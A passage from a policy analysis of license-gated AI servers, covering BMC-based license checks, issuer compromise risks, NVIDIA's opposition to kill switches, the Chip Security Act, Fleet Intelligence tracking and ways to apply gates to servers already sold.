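An intruder who controls a server's BMC can already turn the server off or damage it, so a gate would add little to the harm they could do to a single server. They could also corrupt the stored license, which would keep the server off until the issuer replaced the license. The gate's connection to the issuer would create another way into the management network, although operators could limit this risk with a relay that passes only license files.

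The larger change is that an error or compromise at one issuer could affect many operators. Suppose an issuer licenses 100 operators with 1,000 servers each. To shut down all 100,000 servers today, an attacker would have to get into 100 management networks, even if every BMC had the same flaw. With license gating, an attacker who took over the issuer could block every renewal without entering any of those networks. An innocent mistake by the issuer could affect as many servers.

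This kind of concentration has some precedent. Whoever holds a server maker's firmware-signing key can already reach many operators, but only if those operators install the update. With a license gate, servers stop if no new license arrives.

An attacker who seized the issuer could not stop servers immediately, because the attacker could not cancel the licenses already stored in their BMCs. Operators would have as much time to respond as in an ordinary issuer outage.

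### NVIDIA's objection and the H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The United States had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier, and NVIDIA hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed U.S. AI experts as saying NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned that U.S. lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports the accusation more strongly, as a claim that the H20 already contained tracking and remote-shutdown technology.

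The Chinese regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors of any kind. Because the accusation was based on unnamed experts, it is weak evidence about the chip, but it is a better indication of how a foreign government may react to the mere possibility of a remote off-switch.

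A few days later, NVIDIA published its general case against such switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." NVIDIA argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can disable a system, whereas a kill switch is a single point of failure by design. It says hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of the switch, and the damage could extend well beyond AI companies because NVIDIA's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also argues that customers would have reason to distrust American technology even if nobody ever used the switch.

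NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access alone undermined users' confidence. The company also rejects the comparison with features that erase a lost phone, because phone owners choose and control those. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake.

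NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because it wants to keep selling to customers who fear American control. Its own virtual-GPU software slows to an idle level without a license, although customers choose that software and can run the license server themselves. NVIDIA seems to accept such controls only when customers consent to them. When it later announced monitoring software for data centers, it emphasized that the service was optional, that customers would install it themselves and that the software could not change a GPU's settings. By that standard, a mandatory license gate would be unacceptable even if it worked well.

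### Three replies

The first reply is that a license gate needs no remote shutdown command. Petrie's design, which he calls a "deadman's switch", stops the chip when its authorization runs out, so a hacker has no off signal to send. This answers the objection about sudden sabotage fairly well, but not the objection about control. In NVIDIA's analogy, the dealer would no longer have a remote control, but the driver would need the dealer's permission every 90 days to keep driving. BMCs also accept remote power commands for ordinary administration, so a server with a BMC gate would still have a remote off-switch.

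Another reply is that outsiders could audit an open design. Petrie recommends independent auditors, outside attempts to break the system and rewards for people who report flaws. Open firmware would make it harder to hide a command, if operators could also confirm that their BMCs run the published code. But published code can still be insecure. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists the open-source OpenBMC among the affected products, alongside firmware from HPE, Dell and Supermicro. Customers also cannot learn from a code audit whether the issuer will renew their license next year.

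Having several issuers comes closest to answering the objection. With a rule that two of three key holders must approve each license, someone who stole one key or pressured one holder could not license a smuggler or stop an honest operator. If the holders were the United States, the buyer's country and a neutral country, the United States could no longer cut off the buyer alone. But the other two could keep licensing servers that the United States considered smuggled, so it would have little reason to accept this arrangement for export controls. The arrangement makes more sense for a halt that all three countries have agreed to, because each would want protection against the others.

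### Refusing renewals for political reasons

A government could let the licenses run out on servers belonging to an ally it was in a trade dispute with, or to a newspaper or research group that had criticized it. It would not need to announce anything, since an unexplained delay has the same effect as a refusal. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through its hardware. Such fears already extend beyond chips. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that 75% of European businesses fear a U.S. "tech kill switch".

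Cryptography can stop someone from signing a license without permission, but it can't force a key holder to sign one, so protection against unfair refusals has to come mainly from law.

Such a law could require the issuer to renew every license unless it sends the operator a written refusal, with reasons, by a deadline. It could also allow refusal only for specific reasons, such as an unapproved sale, evidence of tampering or a failed inspection. Criticism of the government or an unrelated trade dispute would not be grounds for refusal. Regularly publishing the number of refusals by country and reason would help outsiders notice a pattern, but it would not expose a false reason in a single case.

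An operator would then need time to appeal. With the sample license, the server could run for 37 days after it first requested a renewal. If the issuer took five of those days to answer, the operator would have 32 left. If an appeal took 60 days, the server would be off for the last 28.

An independent tribunal could prevent this if the BMC also accepted a temporary license signed with the tribunal's own key. One 30-day license would cover the gap. The BMC should accept only one until it receives the issuer's next regular license. Otherwise, a thief with the tribunal's key could keep servers running forever. The extra month would also help dishonest operators. With 24-hour licenses, an appeal would be almost useless unless the tribunal could grant an extension within hours.

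If the BMC could throttle the accelerators reliably, slowing the server during the appeal might be fairer to both sides than stopping it, because the operator would lose less if the refusal was wrong.

Individual appeals would not work for a halt, where the issuer would refuse licenses to thousands of operators at once for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The law could require a separate decision to authorize a halt, perhaps a legislative vote that expires after 30 days unless legislators renew it.

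Domestic law would protect a foreign ally less than a domestic critic. The ally might have no right to appeal in the issuer's courts, and the issuer's government could claim that national security overrides the usual procedure. The ally's best protection would be to negotiate before buying the servers, asking for a share of the signing key or for licenses that last several years, though such long licenses would leave the issuer little ability to enforce anything. The ally could also buy servers without a gate. That may become easier if chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated, as Ansari expects, and each politically motivated refusal would give other countries another reason to find a different supplier.

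## Do governments or manufacturers require anything like this?

As far as public sources show, no government or manufacturer requires an AI server to hold a license before it will run. The requirements now taking shape concern the location of AI chips. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that some of its foreign customers must use its tracking software, and the U.S. Congress is close to passing a law on locating exported chips. A congressman also plans a bill that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

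### NVIDIA's tracking requirement

A new NVIDIA rule will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free service that NVIDIA introduced in 2025. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, uses the records in audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

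NVIDIA describes the tool as a monitoring service for data centers. It works as follows:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, under each server's operating system. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service readings such as temperature, power use and errors.
2. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with its own key.
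3. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The result, a pass or a fail, appears on the operator's dashboard.

The attestation steps work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but cannot verify them this way.

NVIDIA describes the identity check in more detail than the location check. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the location evidence comes from server readings and communication delays. Light would need about 25 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back, so a reply that reached Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not have come from Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes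 delays. The reply must also provably come from the GPU in question, or an operator could answer from a different machine.

Fleet Intelligence cannot switch anything off. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code so customers can check what it collects. The operator can also remove the agent, since it runs on the host. The GPUs would then disappear from NVIDIA's records but keep computing.

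The daily attestation is nevertheless close to the check-in that a license gate would need. The main difference is that Fleet Intelligence sends the result to a dashboard, whereas an issuer would use it to decide whether to renew the server's license. NVIDIA opposes kill switches and has shown no sign of wanting to use attestation this way.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the committee vote as 42 to 0.

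Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further revision on June 28 as an addition to the House defense bill. It would require exported AI chips, and computers that contain them, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The term sounds like a circuit, but several kinds of evidence would qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
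- regular statements from a U.S.-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks that measure the delay in a reply to a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

If Commerce accepted audits, a company could comply without changing its servers. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also record each chip's location and user, and require companies to supply that information.

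The June text would give Commerce a year to write the final rule. If the act became law on December 31, 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Deadline | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the first mechanisms |
| December 2028 | Finish its first assessment of possible enhancements |
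| December 2030 | Require enhancements from that assessment, if it chooses to |

The enhancements matter most for a license gate. Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, and a license gate could be one of them. For each method, Commerce would estimate the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and the cost of getting around the method on a large scale.

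However, the June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in approved places.) A license gate would presumably fall under this clause, even though it needs no shutdown signal, because an unlicensed server would not function. The clause stops short of banning Commerce from requiring such a mechanism, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. If Commerce tried to require a license gate, companies would probably challenge it in court.

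Earlier wording of the Chip Security Act was more open to disabling chips. The House Rules Committee's marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) contains the phrase "prevent, hinder, and detect" to describe what enhancements should do about unauthorized use. The corresponding line in the June 2026 text covers only detecting illegal diversion.

The requirements have also been delayed and made more optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March 2026 version with the original and found that the deadline for the first mechanisms had moved from 180 days to one year. The original also obliged Commerce to require suitable enhancements, while the March version only allowed it to. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the June text confirms both changes. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a requirement that companies report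 any failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be, which was mandatory in the March version.

### The defense bill and its opponents

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

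Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. On December 4, they were still expected to release the final bill within days. Its wording, including the clause on kill switches, may differ from the June text.

Supporters mostly argue that export controls cannot work if nobody knows where the chips go. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, expects it to make smuggling harder and U.S. technology less accessible to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. At the December 3 hearing, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

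The bill also gives chipmakers a commercial reason to accept tracking, since a government that can locate chips may approve more sales. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection could make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to more countries. The June text would have Commerce recommend such changes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the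 magazine's questions.

Foster's account is secondhand, but NVIDIA made tracking mandatory for some customers less than three weeks later, which supports his view that some form of tracking is feasible. The association's objection may still apply to older chips and to smaller companies that have no equivalent of Fleet Intelligence. The objection does not settle whether a license gate is feasible, because the bill is about finding chips, not stopping them.

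Other opponents worry about the effect on business. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to pass the defense bill in a form that does not harm the AI chip industry. Beijing objects that the measures threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too weak because it calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a dishonest operator could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

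### The remote access rule

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them over the internet in another country. In November 2026, BIS issued rules to close this gap. According to Martin, companies must now get an export license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. NVIDIA has promised to apply the rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

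An export license under these rules permits a sale, but the server does not check the license or stop working if it expires. If the buyer later rents the server to a prohibited customer, the government can investigate the buyer and refuse future sales, but the server will keep running.

A BMC license gate would not detect prohibited renters by itself, because the BMC can identify the server but not its remote users. To enforce a remote access rule, the issuer would need reliable customer records from the cloud company before each renewal. If the company refused to provide them, the issuer could let the license expire, but that would also stop the work of every legitimate customer on the server.

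### From tracking to enforcement

The steps toward a license gate have gone furthest where they only produce information:

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers can choose to have NVIDIA monitor their GPUs | Available since 2025 |
| A manufacturer makes monitoring mandatory | Announced by NVIDIA for non-U.S. neoclouds |
| The law requires evidence that exported chips are in approved places | In the Chip Security Act, not yet law |
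| The government refuses new exports to companies that break the rules | Possible under existing export controls |
| A GPU needs a license to operate | Foster plans a bill |
| A BMC keeps an unlicensed server off | No known requirement or bill |

In 2025, Foster proposed going beyond tracking and stopping unlicensed chips from booting, but the June text of the Chip Security Act does not include this idea. He now plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's summary does not specify what the chip would connect to or who would issue the licenses. His proposal concerns the GPU, so it would favor a lock in the accelerator over one in the BMC.

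Tracking can also succeed without leading to enforcement in the machine. If NVIDIA and Commerce find that refusing future sales deters most diversion, they will have less reason to accept the false stops a gate would cause. The case for a gate on new machines will look stronger if they find thousands of chips in China and cannot get them back.

### Who would have to build a BMC gate?

A law requiring NVIDIA to add a license check to its GPUs could cover most of the market for advanced AI chips by regulating one company. BMC firmware comes from many more companies. Some server makers adapt AMI's firmware, while others write their own or build on OpenBMC. If ten manufacturers each sold 20 AI server models and released BMC firmware for each model four times a year, a regulator that wanted to test the gate in every release would have to test 800 releases a year.

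The law would therefore have to regulate the finished server instead of the firmware developers. It could specify a common license format and require each exporter to show that its servers stay off without a valid license. NVIDIA could also sell GPU baseboards only to server makers whose BMCs pass such a test. This would avoid tracking down every firmware developer, but NVIDIA would have to choose to do it or be legally required to.

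A large cloud company that builds its own BMC firmware may also hold the key that signs it, so a second signature from an independent reviewer would be essential. Cloud companies would probably resist the second signature because it could delay urgent security fixes.

Lawmakers might avoid that dispute with exemptions like those in the Chip Security Act. Under the June text, a U.S. cloud company that keeps firm control of its chips abroad could comply by regularly stating that it can account for them, if Commerce accepted this method. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. A license gate with the same exemptions could still help against smuggling, but it could not enforce a general halt because it would not cover many of the largest AI clusters.

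### Reaching servers already sold

The June text would apply enhanced mechanisms when a company exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that stayed with the same owner in the same place would normally be unaffected. Operators could keep such servers on their existing firmware, and a U.S. agency has limited power to compel a foreign company with no business in the United States.

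Sellers and governments do have some indirect ways to get a gate onto older machines.

A *condition of sale* is the simplest option for new servers. The buyer agrees to keep the gate's firmware installed and to get the seller's approval before reselling. The seller can sue a buyer who breaks the contract, but someone who later buys the server secondhand may never have agreed to its terms. For servers already sold, the seller would have to persuade the owner to accept new terms.

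Manufacturers could make warranty and support conditional on accepting license controls, though this wouldn't work for smuggled servers. The threat of losing repairs might persuade a cloud company that depends on quick replacements. Withholding security fixes would be harsher and would leave honest operators exposed to attackers.

*Access to future purchases* is probably the strongest commercial lever, because cloud companies need new chips to stay competitive. NVIDIA may already be using it to get companies to accept tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud providers there must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped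 its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks, and could result in "vilifying an entire region".

*Export license terms* could make the same demand legally binding. Commerce could approve a shipment to Malaysia on condition that the buyer installs gated firmware on the new servers and its older ones. A buyer that broke the condition could face penalties under export law as well as the loss of future supplies. The host country might object to a foreign agency deciding whether servers on its territory may run, and its privacy or data laws might restrict what the servers can report. The June text already requires Commerce to allow for such laws in its tracking rules.

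Suppose a cloud company with 500 older servers orders 500 new ones, and the seller insists on gated firmware for all 1,000. The company would have to supply an attestation report from each old server's BMC, since Fleet Intelligence attests only the GPUs. If it had secretly sold 50 of the old servers, it could produce only 450 reports. The seller would learn that 50 were missing before shipping the new servers, but the gate could not stop those 50 from running, because nobody would have installed it on them.
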